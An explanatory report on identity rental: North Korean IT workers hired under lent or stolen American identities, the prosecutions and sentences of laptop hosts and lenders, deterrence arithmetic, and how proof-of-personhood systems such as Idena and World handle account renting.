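The improvement depends on the two tests being independent, and real signals often aren't. A woman who has just moved to another state to look after her father may have an old licence, a new address, an unfamiliar internet connection and strange working hours, all because of the move. Together, these four signals are not much stronger evidence than one, so a sensible investigator would ask about the move before treating them as separate evidence.

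A willing lender makes the first test worse without the employer noticing. If comparing records caught only 10% of people working behind lent identities (again an invented figure), it would still flag the same 20 honest applicants, and only about one flagged person in 200 would be an impostor. The list of flagged people would be almost as long as before, so the employer could easily believe that the test was still working.

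### How long impostors go unnoticed

The published cases offer surprisingly few times from hiring to discovery.

| Case | What raised suspicion | Time from hiring to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nisos, 2025 | Records and interview answers | Suspected before any offer |
| LevelBlue's customer, 2025 | Login patterns | No more than 10 days |
| KnowBe4, 2024 | Malware alerts | Hiring date not given; laptop cut off about 25 minutes after the first alert |
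| Amazon, reported in December 2025 | Typing delay | Unclear; a few days of monitoring after the alarm |
| Secureworks' case | Poor work, then extortion | Unclear |
| Fake start-up, 2026 | Researchers knew from the start | Does not apply |
| US federal agency, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The federal case became public on 28 July 2026, when Todd Hemmen, a senior FBI cyber official, told a conference in Washington that the bureau had found a North Korean working remotely for the federal government the week before, according to 설 (2026), in *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력*. He said the FBI was still working out what had happened and that far more such cases involved private companies. He did not name the agency or the job. Federal News Network, which broke the story, thought the worker was probably a contractor, because direct federal employees undergo extensive background investigations.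 If so, the case resembles Amazon's, in which the worker came through a staffing agency.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned company's investigations of break-ins during 2025, puts the median time before an intrusion is discovered at 14 days. For espionage and North Korean IT workers combined, the figure is 122 days, according to Endigest, a service that publishes AI-written summaries of company blogs. Four months is a more believable guide than ten days because it is based on many cases rather than anecdotes. But the figure doesn't separate the two groups, and spies who break in through software may take much more or much less time to find than a programmer on the payroll.

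All of these times come from detected cases, so they are a biased sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 impostors start work on the same day, and employers find 30 within two weeks, another 15 within a year, and the other 55 never. The median time to discovery among the 45 known cases is less than two weeks, even though most of the impostors are never caught. Publicity adds to the bias, since a security company would rather write about a worker it caught in ten days than one it missed for two years. Mandiant's figures may instead be biased toward longer times, because companies tend to call in outside investigators when a case is serious.

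Employers also have reasons to keep quiet. Megan Mocho, a litigator quoted in Holland & Knight's *FBI Investigating North Korean Remote IT Staffer Working for U.S. Agency* (2026), said that companies that fail to vet remote workers properly may face legal risks over privacy, data security and false claims for government money. Authorities can also be slow to disclose cases. South Korean police detected a suspected North Korean at a private company in 2025 but did not disclose it until October 2026, as the first such case they had made public, according to Park.

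Estimates of the total are therefore loose. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) claimed that nearly every Fortune 500 company had hired a North Korean worker and was hiding it. The security company CrowdStrike said in Fox News' *North Korea's fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026) that it was finding one or two suspected cases a day, or roughly 365 to 730 a year. One worker with several jobs could account for several of these suspected cases. NBC News reported that CrowdStrike also counted a 220% rise in fraudulent hires during 2025. Some of that rise is probably real, but companies were also looking much harder by then, and a count of detections can't show how much each contributed. None of these figures include couriers, freelancers and others who rent accounts for ordinary reasons.

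## Prosecutions, penalties and whether they deter

North Korean workers who rent identities seldom go to prison, because most of them live in China. In April 2026 the Justice Department said that eight other people indicted over the scheme that Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped run were still at large. Most of the people serving sentences are Americans who hosted laptops or lent their names.

### The defendants

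The table relies mainly on Justice Department announcements, including the one reprinted in HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme*. Revenue means the salaries employers paid. Prosecutors often give one total for a whole scheme, so the same money can appear beside more than one name. No court has convicted Michael Bostelle or Juan Pena Carrillo, and their rows contain only allegations.

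| Defendant | Role | Identities | US companies | Revenue | Personal takings | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang | US manager, shell companies | At least 80 stolen (whole scheme) | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Part of nearly $700,000 shared by six people | 108 months |
| Christina Chapman | Host, handled wages | 68 stolen | 309 | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
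| Zhenxing Wang | Host, shell companies | Same scheme as Kejia Wang | Same scheme | Same scheme | Part of the same $700,000 | 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Broker | Up to 871 "proxy identities" | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Not stated | 60 months |
| Erick Prince | Supplied workers through his company, host | False and stolen, number not stated | More than 64 (whole scheme) | More than $943,000 (whole scheme) | $89,000 | 18 months |
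| Matthew Knoot | Host | 1 stolen | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong | Lender | His own | At least 13 | More than $970,000 | Not stated | 15 months |
| Alexander Travis | Lender and host, soldier | His own | Not stated | Part of $1.28 million (three Georgia defendants) | At least $51,397 | 12 months |
| Jason Salazar | Lender and host | His own | Not stated | Part of the same $1.28 million | At least $4,500 | No prison term announced |
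| Audricus Phagnasay | Lender and host | His own | Not stated | Part of the same $1.28 million | At least $3,450 | No prison term announced |
| John Kurrle | Lender and host | His own and one other person's | Nine job offers | Not stated | Not stated | Pleaded guilty; sentencing due 28 January 2027 |
| Michael Bostelle (alleged) | Lender and host | His own name, with a fraudulent licence | More than 70 (whole scheme) | About $3 million (whole scheme) | Not stated | Awaiting trial |
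| Juan Pena Carrillo (alleged) | Host | Various names | 5 employers paid him | Part of the same $3 million | Received about $190,000; share kept not stated | Awaiting trial |

The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* reports a prison term for Travis but only forfeiture orders for Salazar and Phagnasay. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* lists all three among the people judges have sent to prison. The Justice Department's announcement is the better source, because prosecutors would be unlikely to leave out a prison term.

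### The charges

The standard charge is wire fraud conspiracy, which means agreeing with someone else to obtain money by deception using electronic communications. It carries up to 20 years in prison. Chapman, Didenko, both Wangs, Prince, Vong, Kurrle and the three Georgia defendants pleaded guilty to it. The charge fits identity lenders as well as people who use stolen names, because both deceive the employer about who will do the work.

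Prosecutors add other charges depending on what else the defendant did. Chapman and both Wangs also admitted conspiring to launder money. Chapman and Didenko pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, which adds a mandatory two years to the sentence for the fraud. Prosecutors can't bring that charge against someone who lent only his own identity, because it requires the use of another person's.

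The Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* lists the widest range of charges, in the case against Prince and four others. Prosecutors charged all five with conspiring to commit wire and mail fraud, launder money, transfer false identification documents and damage a protected computer. The computer charge presumably reflects the remote-access software that the hosts installed without the employers' permission. Prosecutors charged only the two North Koreans with conspiring to break sanctions law.

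Kejia Wang knew that a former classmate involved in the scheme was North Korean, but pleaded guilty only to conspiracies to commit wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. As in Chapman's case, none of these charges depended on the workers' nationality.

### What separates long sentences from short ones

The longest sentences went to the people whose schemes brought in the most money. Chapman, whose scheme brought in $17.1 million, and the Wangs, whose scheme brought in more than $5 million, received between 92 and 108 months. Everyone sentenced over a scheme worth less than $1.5 million, except Didenko, received 18 months or less. This pattern is expected because federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for frauds that cause larger losses.

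Companies can lose more than the salaries they paid. Knoot's workers earned more than $250,000, but the companies spent over $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems. In the Wang case, legal fees, repairs and other damage came to at least $3 million.

The amount of money earned doesn't fully explain the length of the sentences. Chapman's workers earned more than three times as much as the Wangs' did, yet Kejia Wang's sentence was six months longer than hers. He managed other hosts, met his contacts in China and helped run a scheme in which somebody overseas took arms-controlled data from a defence contractor. A different judge also sentenced him. It isn't clear from the announcements how much weight either judge gave to the details of each case.

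Sentences were also longer when the workers used stolen identities. All six defendants who worked with stolen identities received at least 18 months, while the four who lent only their own received 15 months or less. The Massachusetts man who rented out driver accounts in stolen names received 70 months, which fits the same pattern. But most of the stolen-identity schemes were also larger, so it's hard to tell the two effects apart.

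Prince and Vong are the most useful cases to compare because both involved a little under $1 million in salaries. Prince supplied workers who he knew were using false and stolen identities, and received 18 months. Vong lent his own identity and received 15 months, followed by six months of home confinement during his supervised release. If these cases are typical, using stolen identities adds only a little to the sentence when the amounts are similar, but two cases with different judges can't establish that.

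Travis received the longest sentence of the three Georgia defendants, although the least salary was paid in his name. He was on active duty in the US Army at the time, and a judge might reasonably expect more of a soldier. He also kept more than eleven times as much money as Salazar. Knoot's case suggests that obstruction matters too. He lied to investigators and destroyed evidence, and he received the same 18 months as Prince, whose scheme was about four times as large.

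### Two lenders with government work

Vong is the clearest example of a lender whose documents were all genuine. Fortune wrote that he had "essentially rented out" his identity. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, a man in Shenyang, China, applied under Vong's name in January 2023 for a developer's job at a Virginia company. The job was open only to US citizens. The résumé listed a degree and 16 years of experience, but Vong had neither a degree nor any experience in software development.

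In March Vong attended an online interview with the chief executive and showed his own driving licence and passport. The company hired him and assigned him to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract involving software that government agencies use to manage sensitive information about national defence. The FAA authorised him to receive an identity card for its buildings and systems. Vong installed remote-access software on the company's laptop, and the man in Shenyang did the programming until July.

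The company paid Vong more than $28,000 for those four months, and he sent part of the money abroad. At least 13 companies, including this one, hired him between 2021 and 2024, and several of them also assigned him to government agencies. He would have passed a citizenship check every time. But his claimed career was false, and the company could have tested it by watching him write code.

Kurrle, a 62-year-old from Gainesville, Virginia, had a top secret security clearance, which made his identity even more valuable to lend. He worked for a defence contractor from June to August 2025, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). He let people abroad apply for remote jobs under his identity and a third person's, received the laptops at home and enabled remote access to them. He pleaded guilty on 28 October 2026.

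The applications led to nine job offers. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, puts the number of applications at almost 100 and calls the success rate limited. But Kurrle's rate of roughly one offer for every eleven applications is about 200 times that of the North Korean team that Nisos followed, which received about one for every 2,200. Some of the gap must come from the North Korean team's habit of applying for almost anything. But if even a small part comes from Kurrle's clearance and real career, that explains why recruiters would go to the trouble of finding someone like Kurrle.

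### Didenko's brokerage

Most facilitators in these cases worked for one group of renters, but Didenko, a Ukrainian living in Kyiv, ran a business that anyone could use. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes his website, where overseas IT workers could buy or rent stolen identities. From 2021, his customers used them to get hired through freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania.

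He also paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers in their homes, and he gave customers access to money-transfer services so they could be paid without opening an account in person at an American bank. A programmer abroad could get a name, an American address and a way to receive wages from him alone, whereas Chapman's workers had to get the names from someone else.

Didenko managed as many as 871 identities at his peak, but his customers got jobs at only 40 US companies. Some of the identities may have had no customer yet, and customers may have used others for small freelance jobs that prosecutors didn't count. He may also have kept spares to replace accounts that platforms banned.

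His profits aren't public. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, but a forfeiture can include money that belonged to other people in the scheme. The Justice Department said when he pleaded guilty in November 2025 that agents had already seized more than $570,000 of that sum. It changed the figure to about $181,000, without explanation, when a judge sentenced him the following February.

Because the business was so central, it was easy to disrupt once investigators had found it. On 16 May 2024 the department seized the website's address and redirected its visitors to the FBI. Polish police arrested Didenko that month, and Poland extradited him at the end of the year. The judge who had sentenced Chapman to 102 months sentenced him to 60. The mandatory term for aggravated identity theft accounts for 24 of those 60 months, so without that charge his sentence would have been much closer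 to Prince's.

### The October 2026 charges

Bostelle, of Pennsylvania, and Pena Carrillo, of Texas, are the latest Americans to face charges as part of a larger group. The four-count indictment accuses them of wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. It also lists ten people in China and two whose identities remain under seal. The Justice Department says the scheme ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and believes the money went to organisations that North Korea controls.

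Prosecutors allege that Bostelle supplied his own name and a fraudulent driving licence to help a remote worker get a job, as Otto reports, and that Pena Carrillo hosted laptops under various names. If the allegation is true, Bostelle's real name still needed a forged licence, perhaps because the licence had to show the face of whoever attended the interview. The indictment also accuses the group of filing false employment records with three federal agencies in the names of more than 25 victims of identity theft. Those filings may explain the identity theft charge, since Bostelle could not have faced one for lending only his own name.

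### When lending pays

A simple calculation shows how likely conviction would have to be before lending stopped making financial sense. Suppose a lender earns a fee F, has a chance p of being convicted, and faces a penalty worth L if that happens. Assume also that a convicted lender has to give up the fee, as most of these defendants did. Lending pays on average when

(1 − p)F > pL, which is the same as p < F / (F + L).

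Chapman earned $176,850 in fees and was sentenced to 102 months in prison. If a month in prison is as bad as losing $5,000, which is an assumption without data behind it, her sentence was equivalent to losing $510,000. Her fees would then have outweighed the risk at any chance of conviction below about 26% (176,850 / 686,850).

The 26% applies to her whole three years of hosting. It corresponds to a chance of a little over 9% in each year, which sounds much less reassuring to a host who plans to continue. The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of a month in prison:

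| Defendant | Fee | Sentence | Threshold at $2,000 a month | At $5,000 | At $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | $176,850 | 102 months | 46% | 26% | 15% |
| Prince | $89,000 | 18 months | 71% | 50% | 33% |
| Travis | $51,397 | 12 months | 68% | 46% | 30% |
| Knoot | $15,100 | 18 months | 30% | 14% | 8% |

Knoot's sentence was less than a fifth of Chapman's, but it was longer relative to what he earned. Prince received the same sentence as Knoot but made nearly six times as much money. A small host like Lexi, who gets $100 a month, would fare even worse, earning only $1,200 in a year. If she faced an 18-month sentence and each month in prison is valued at the assumed $5,000, hosting for a year would pay only if her chance of conviction were below about 1.3%.

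Hosts also gain less than they collect in fees. Chapman's work was close to a full-time job, so she gave up whatever else she could have earned. If she could have made half as much honestly, her real gain was about $88,000 and her threshold falls to 15%. This matters less for people who only lend their names, since that takes little time.

#### Forfeiture can outweigh prison

The calculation so far leaves out forfeiture, which the judge ordered for all three Georgia defendants: $193,265 for Travis, $409,876 for Salazar and $681,926 for Phagnasay. The total, $1,285,067, matches the roughly $1.28 million in salaries that employers paid in the scheme, so the court apparently made each man liable for all the wages earned in his name, including the part that went overseas.

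On that reading, Travis kept about 27% of the salaries, which is within the range that recruiters offer. Salazar kept about 1% and Phagnasay half a percent. The department gives their earnings as minimums, so investigators may have missed some payments. If they missed none, Salazar and Phagnasay got almost none of the money, although they lent their names, received laptops and helped the workers pass employers' checks.

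Phagnasay's order is nearly 200 times what he is known to have earned. If he had to pay all of it, lending would have made financial sense only if the chance of conviction was below 0.5%, even with no time in prison. But a 25-year-old who earned $3,450 from the scheme is unlikely to have $681,926, so the government may be unable to collect it all. He could still owe the money for years.

#### Why lenders may not reason this way

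A lender needs to know F, L and p to make this calculation, and most know only F. The penalty depends partly on the total salaries, which a lender can't see if the worker opens the bank accounts. Nobody outside the FBI can say much about the chance of conviction. A host who believes he is helping a foreign company with its computers will assume that chance is zero.

According to the FBI, recruiters look for people who need money quickly, and such people may care much more about this month's rent than about a trial three years away. The requests also tend to grow. Somebody who starts by keeping one laptop plugged in may later take a drug test for a stranger, without ever having decided whether the whole arrangement was worth it.

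Others risk far more than the sentence. A fraud conviction would probably end a soldier's career, and a man with a top secret clearance could lose the work that depends on it. Travis and Kurrle both went ahead even though they had more to lose than most hosts.

### Laws against lending itself

American prosecutors have to show that a lender joined in deceiving somebody. Singapore and China also have rules against the handover itself. In Singapore it can be an offence to hand over the credentials for Singpass, the national digital identity residents use to log in to public and private services. China has rules against lending phone cards and payment accounts.

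The two countries protect different layers of verification. A Singpass login directly verifies a person's identity, and sharing it once could expose many services. Other companies use phone cards and payment accounts to verify new customers, so a rule against lending these cards and accounts can protect companies the lender has never dealt with.

Authorities can apply a rule against handing over a login before the renter has defrauded anybody, and in principle they need less evidence to do so. In a fraud case, investigators must reconstruct what the lender knew about the job, the employer and the worker. Under this rule, they could start with the fact that he handed over the login. A clear rule is also easier to explain to a student who has just seen an advertisement offering to rent his account.

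A law against handing over credentials risks catching people who have done little wrong, such as an old man who gives his daughter his login so that she can book his medical appointments, or somebody who falls for a convincing message from a fake bank. Its fairness depends on what prosecutors must prove about the person's knowledge and purpose, and on which cases they choose to bring.

Neither kind of rule would cover everything that happens at a laptop farm. Lexi hosts a machine in another person's name, and she doesn't have to give anyone her own login. Prosecutors would still need fraud or computer charges for hosts like her.

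### Do the penalties deter?

The Justice Department and the FBI began their joint campaign against American facilitators in March 2024, and courts have imposed all ten sentences in the table since then. These sentences show that the authorities can find and convict facilitators, but not what proportion they catch, because nobody knows how many facilitators there are.

Arrest figures make the risk to a small host look low. HSToday's *DOJ Cracks Down on North Korean Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Companies* reports only one arrest alongside the searches of 29 suspected farms announced in June 2025. The Texas operation, at more than 40 homes, had led to no arrests when Tom's Hardware reported on it. In the Wang scheme, the Justice Department's sentencing announcement covers only two of the six US facilitators who shared the proceeds.

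But an arrest can come long after a search. Agents searched Knoot's home in August 2023, and prosecutors charged him a year later. Some of the Texas hosts may still face charges, and others may have avoided charges by cooperating. The arrest counts, one for 29 searches and zero for 40, are therefore not estimates of p. Hosts who hear about these operations may still treat the counts as estimates, which would weaken the deterrent effect of an 18-month sentence.

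#### What pay can show

If convictions deterred people, recruiters would probably have to pay more for the same task. Published offers range from 10% to 50% of a salary, but they can't be used to test this because the tasks, teams and dates all differ, and nobody has tracked the pay for one task over several years. Lexi's pay doesn't seem to include extra for the risk, but she didn't know whom she was working for, so she could hardly have asked for it.

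Even a clear rise in pay could mean either that fewer people are willing to help or that North Korean teams want more helpers than before. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many people refuse. Recruiters' chat logs, like those Heiner examined, could contain that information. A rising share of recruits who mention prison before they stop replying would be good evidence of deterrence.

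#### What wider recruitment can show

The FBI's October 2026 warning is the best available evidence that enforcement has changed how the workers behave. According to the FBI, they use more facilitators partly to counter law enforcement and partly to hold more jobs at once. Evidently, they can still find people to help.

It is less clear whether prosecutions deter potential lenders. Recruiters may be searching more widely because the people they used to approach now refuse. Their preference for recruits who ask few questions would fit that explanation, since anyone who looks up the arrangement will find Chapman's sentence within minutes. But recruiters would also search more widely if almost everyone still agreed and they wanted more hosts. The FBI has not published how often people refuse, so its account is consistent with both explanations.

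The timing of individual cases is a little more informative. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a judge sentenced her that July amid national publicity. Kurrle's identity and clearance were used to apply for jobs that same year. He may not have heard of her, or he may have thought his own case was different. One man's decision to go ahead doesn't show how many others turned down a recruiter after reading about Chapman.

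#### What revenue can show

Estimates of North Korea's income from the trade don't show what happened after courts began sending facilitators to prison either. Fortune (2025) cited a UN estimate of up to $600 million a year, while Holland & Knight (2026) put the figure at $800 million. The gap isn't evidence that the trade grew by a third despite the prosecutions, because the figures come from separate estimates and the higher one matches Treasury's figure for 2024, before almost all of the sentences.

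Total income would also be a poor test of deterrence among lenders, even if somebody measured it every year. Workers can replace an unwilling lender with a stolen identity or subcontract the job to a freelancer in Pakistan, so income could stay the same while the number of willing Americans fell sharply. Income could also fall because employers had improved their checks, even if people were just as willing to lend.

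The Texas operation may deter hosts differently than a long sentence would. A visit from the FBI is probably frightening enough to make a host who earns $100 a month end the arrangement, and it removes any doubt about whether the work is legal. However, the workers can look for new hosts whom the FBI has not visited.

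## Can proof-of-personhood systems stop rental?

A proof-of-personhood system allows each person only one account. It acts earlier than investigators and prosecutors, who usually start work after somebody has used a rented identity. Its designers typically want to distribute votes or money equally, or to keep large numbers of automated accounts off a website, without collecting everybody's passport.

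Proving that an account holder is human and unique doesn't establish who controls the account. Suppose Maria scans her iris, receives the only account she will ever get, and gives Tom the secret key that operates it for $10. The account still belongs to one real person and the system's records are correct, but Tom now casts her vote. If he makes the same deal with 99 other people, he controls 100 votes, all from real people's accounts.

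Tom could instead have tried to get those votes by forging people, either by having software pass the test or by inventing faces. A good enough test of humanness prevents this. He could also have enrolled several times himself, which is called a Sybil attack. A system prevents this by comparing each new applicant with everyone already enrolled. Neither defence stops renting, because every lender is human and enrols only once.

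### The Idena experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and an equal reward. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, traces Idena's history up to May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had some reason to blame its users, but they openly say that the original design failed.

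Idena collected no documents or biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same announced time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story that made sense to a human. An account reached full "human" status after four of these sessions. Because everyone took the test at the same time, one person could usually keep up no more than two accounts, and very rarely three, although that estimate is anecdotal. Bots failed to create accounts during the period studied.

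Idena accounts earned tokens for passing the test and for running a node, a program that helps maintain the ledger. Idena locked 20% of the earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's key could withdraw the stake, but doing so ended the account's verified status. Buying an account was risky because the seller could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the stake right after the sale.

#### How the pools formed

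Idena grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months. Its team noticed that groups of accounts sent their earnings to the same address at the same moment, and that the money then went to exchanges and never came back. Modified versions of the software also appeared that hid the key from the person taking the test. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the test for pay in local currency or found others to do it.

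Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers. Some of the operators' participants never learned that their account had a key, while others had the key but didn't understand what it controlled. The operators are renters in the terms used here, but only some of the participants are lenders, because others thought they were earning money by solving picture puzzles and did not know that anyone was acting under their identity. Idena tried to alert these people with watermarks on the puzzles, but very few left their pools.

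In March 2021, the Idena community let accounts join a pool openly rather than expel the known pools, which would have encouraged them to return in disguise. Each pool ran one node for all its members and had one vote, whatever its size. The operator received the 80% of earnings that Idena didn't lock, and could close a member's account and take the stake. The change made pools visible but also cheaper to run. Accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022, while pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022.

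| Type of account, 7 May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In a small pool | About 12% | About 12% | About 9% |
| In a pool of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

The researchers examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every one, they found signs that someone other than the members had the keys, such as many accounts joining or closing at the same moment. Transfers between pools showed that some shared an operator, leaving 23 separate operations. In May 2022 these controlled at least 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards, and the largest three had 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

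The transactions are good evidence of who controlled the accounts, but not of what the members understood, since a group of well-informed friends could leave the same traces. The researchers argue that most members were puppets because nobody advertised a key-keeping service and no member complained on Idena's forums. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since members who were content with their pay wouldn't complain either. Operators in Russia and Indonesia, who had about 14% of all accounts, did openly say that they paid people to take the tests. As a measure of control alone, 40% may be too low, because it leaves out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of accounts.

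#### What the participants earned

An account's rewards ranged from $1.60 to $98 per session between January 2020 and May 2022, with a median of $14. The operator received that money, and nobody measured how much operators paid their participants.

Ohlhaver and colleagues assume that participants received at least the local wage, which they estimate at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. They allow 15 minutes per session, which comes to about $0.18 and $0.55. They conclude that an operator could keep between 2 and 55 times the local wage, although their figures imply a maximum of about 77 times in Indonesia. Actual pay was probably higher than the local rate, because few people would interrupt their day at a fixed time for 18 cents. Some participants may have received nothing. A video from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part, and it isn't clear whether they got paid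 or thought it was a game.

#### How Idena changed

By May 2022 Idena's members feared the network would collapse. Pool operators sold their tokens as soon as they received them, which pushed the price down. The shrinking number of independent nodes also made the network easier to attack. Because each pool had only one vote, people outside the pools could still outvote the operators and change the rules.

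They adopted "sublinear identity staking", which combines proof of personhood with the older idea of giving more influence to people who lock up more money. "Sublinear" means that doubling the stake less than doubles the benefit. One network of pools, which had reached 1,280 accounts, closed after the change, and the Indonesian pool of more than 1,400 closed after later amendments. According to the researchers, the new rules made puppeteering less attractive but created other problems. The rules also abandoned the principle that every person should count equally, which had been the reason for verifying people.

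### When renting pays

If an identity rents for r per period, and k identities together yield a value of V in that period, renting pays when

kr < V.

Suppose an Idena operator paid each person $3 per session, an invented figure. With 500 people and the median reward of $14, the operator would spend $1,500 and receive $7,000. If the reward fell to $2, the operator would receive $1,000 and lose $500. In this case each identity has the same rent and reward, so renting is profitable whenever the rent is below the reward, however many identities the operator rents.

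The operator also has running costs. Ohlhaver and colleagues write the profit of a pool with *a* accounts as *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*) before March 2021 and *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n* afterwards, where *c* and *m* are the rewards for passing the test and running a node, *t* is the cost of a person's time, which corresponds to the rent, and *n* is the cost of a node. The change that made the pools visible therefore also allowed some pools to survive that would have lost money under the old rules. For example, a pool of 500 accounts that each earn $3.50 in total, with a rent of $3 and a node cost of $1, loses $250 per session under the old rules and makes $249 under the new ones.

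Votes are different because a buyer may gain nothing until they have enough to decide the result. If a community is voting on who receives a $200,000 grant, and 1,000 extra votes would decide it, a buyer paying $30 per vote could win the whole grant for $30,000. Buying only 100 votes would cost $3,000 and probably win nothing. Reducing what each voter receives wouldn't help. The community would have to make the grant smaller or the votes harder to buy.

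A lender agrees only if the rent is worth more to her than the time, risk and inconvenience involved. The minimum rent that lenders will accept varies enormously between countries, but a global system gives every account the same vote or reward. Renters will therefore look for lenders where wages are lowest, as Idena's operators did.

Porobov (2026), in *The Price of Forgery*, proposes a way to measure what an attacker would have to pay. A fund offers money to any verified person who permanently gives up their identity, and raises the offer in small steps. When a wave of accounts takes the money at once, the current offer is the price of forgery. The result depends on the size of the fund as well as the offer, since a $10 fund would attract no serious attacker and a $1 million fund might attract several.

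Porobov intends the price to cover bribed people as well as forged ones. But it is the price of buying an identity outright, and someone who would lend hers for $2 a month might want far more to give it up forever. He also suggests that a person verified by three independent methods has a price roughly equal to the sum of all three, because an attacker would have to forge each one. A willing lender has already passed all three and can lend them together, so the sum doesn't apply to rental.

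### Repeated checks and the trade in World IDs

Idena repeated its test every few weeks, but operators paid people to keep taking it. Face checks for couriers have the same weakness. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, paying people for their time became the best strategy on Idena only after the stake had made buying accounts unattractive. In their view, an open trade in accounts can be a sign that a system hasn't yet developed the defences that would push operators towards puppeteering instead.

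World, the largest of these systems, shows signs of that earlier stage. It was called Worldcoin until 2024 and was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. It scans people's irises with a device called an Orb and gives each person a World ID. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) cites a Chinese news site's report from May 2023 that people in China, where they could not yet sign up, were buying iris verifications from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The people scanned had sent their new World IDs to buyers' phones instead of their own.

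A spokesperson acknowledged "a few hundred instances". That is about 0.02% of the 1.7 million people who had signed up by then, but it includes only the cases the company had found. The company changed the sign-up process and replaced fixed QR codes with ones that change, presumably because anyone can send a picture of a fixed code to another country. It had also said that people could reclaim a World ID through a second scan, which would make buying one risky. But Ohlhaver and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, this option still didn't exist in December 2023. The company admitted that its precautions did not fully prevent collusion.

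A second scan would do little about renting anyway. A lender who receives money every month has no reason to take her identity back.

*Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that the allegations returned in April 2026, when the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT accused World of creating a black market in verified accounts. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* adds that he shared a screenshot of accounts on offer for as little as $0.50. The screenshot is poor evidence that World IDs had become much easier to buy than at the earlier price of $30, because the seller may have had no working accounts, or the accounts may not have been iris-verified.

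World is also trying to make its credential useful in more places. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that the company had struggled to win over ordinary users and was opening its software to any app. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported that by October it was offering tools to banks. A World ID that opens more services is worth more to a renter, but also to its owner, who may become less willing to lend it.

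### Credentials that are costly to share

In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) set out what a privacy-preserving version of such a system should do. An issuer, perhaps a government, gives each person at most one credential, and two websites can't tell that they are dealing with the same holder. Adler and colleagues accept that people may transfer their credentials or have them stolen, and they expect issuers to limit this, for example by making credentials expire. The main aim is to make large-scale deception harder, since an attacker would need one real person for every credential.

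The privacy of personhood credentials makes rental harder to detect, because they are designed to hide the records whose mismatches often expose a rented identity. If each company that hired Christina Chapman's workers had asked only for a personhood credential, it would have seen a valid one from someone it had never hired before.

Cryptographers have tried to discourage people from sharing their credentials. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) describes two methods. One ties the credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the owner's bank account, so sharing the credential also gives away that secret. The other ties all of a person's credentials together by encrypting each credential's secret with another's in a circle, so anyone who gets one can obtain the rest.

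If renting out an account also exposes the lender's own money, she should charge more. A lender who could lose $5,000 and sees a 2% chance that the renter will steal it should want an extra $100, while one with only $50 to lose should want an extra $1. The method therefore deters comfortable people much more than poor ones, and recruiters already look for people who are short of money. Someone who innocently shares a login with his daughter, or loses his phone to a thief, also exposes everything he has.

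Another weakness is that a lender doesn't have to share the secret. She can keep it on her own phone and approve whatever the renter asks for, much as a laptop host keeps the employer's computer at home. Special hardware could let her sell a limited use of the key, such as one vote, and keep the rest. Cryptographers have responded with proofs that somebody has unrestricted access to a key. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that such a proof can't show whether the right person has that access. An Idena operator who had controlled the keys from the beginning could easily have passed.

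Idena's stake had the same limitation. A seller and a buyer each had to worry that the other would withdraw it, but a participant who had never seen the key couldn't. After March 2021, the operator could take the stake when closing an account, so the deposit meant to discourage trading became part of the operator's income.

### Meeting in person

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist who has worked on the problem since 2008, favours events that people attend in person. *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood* (Merino and Ford, 2025) describes an event where people gather in a closed-off area before a deadline, the doors shut, and each person receives one token on the way out. If many towns do this at the same time, nobody can collect two tokens, because nobody can attend two events at once. The organisers don't need anyone's name or iris scan.

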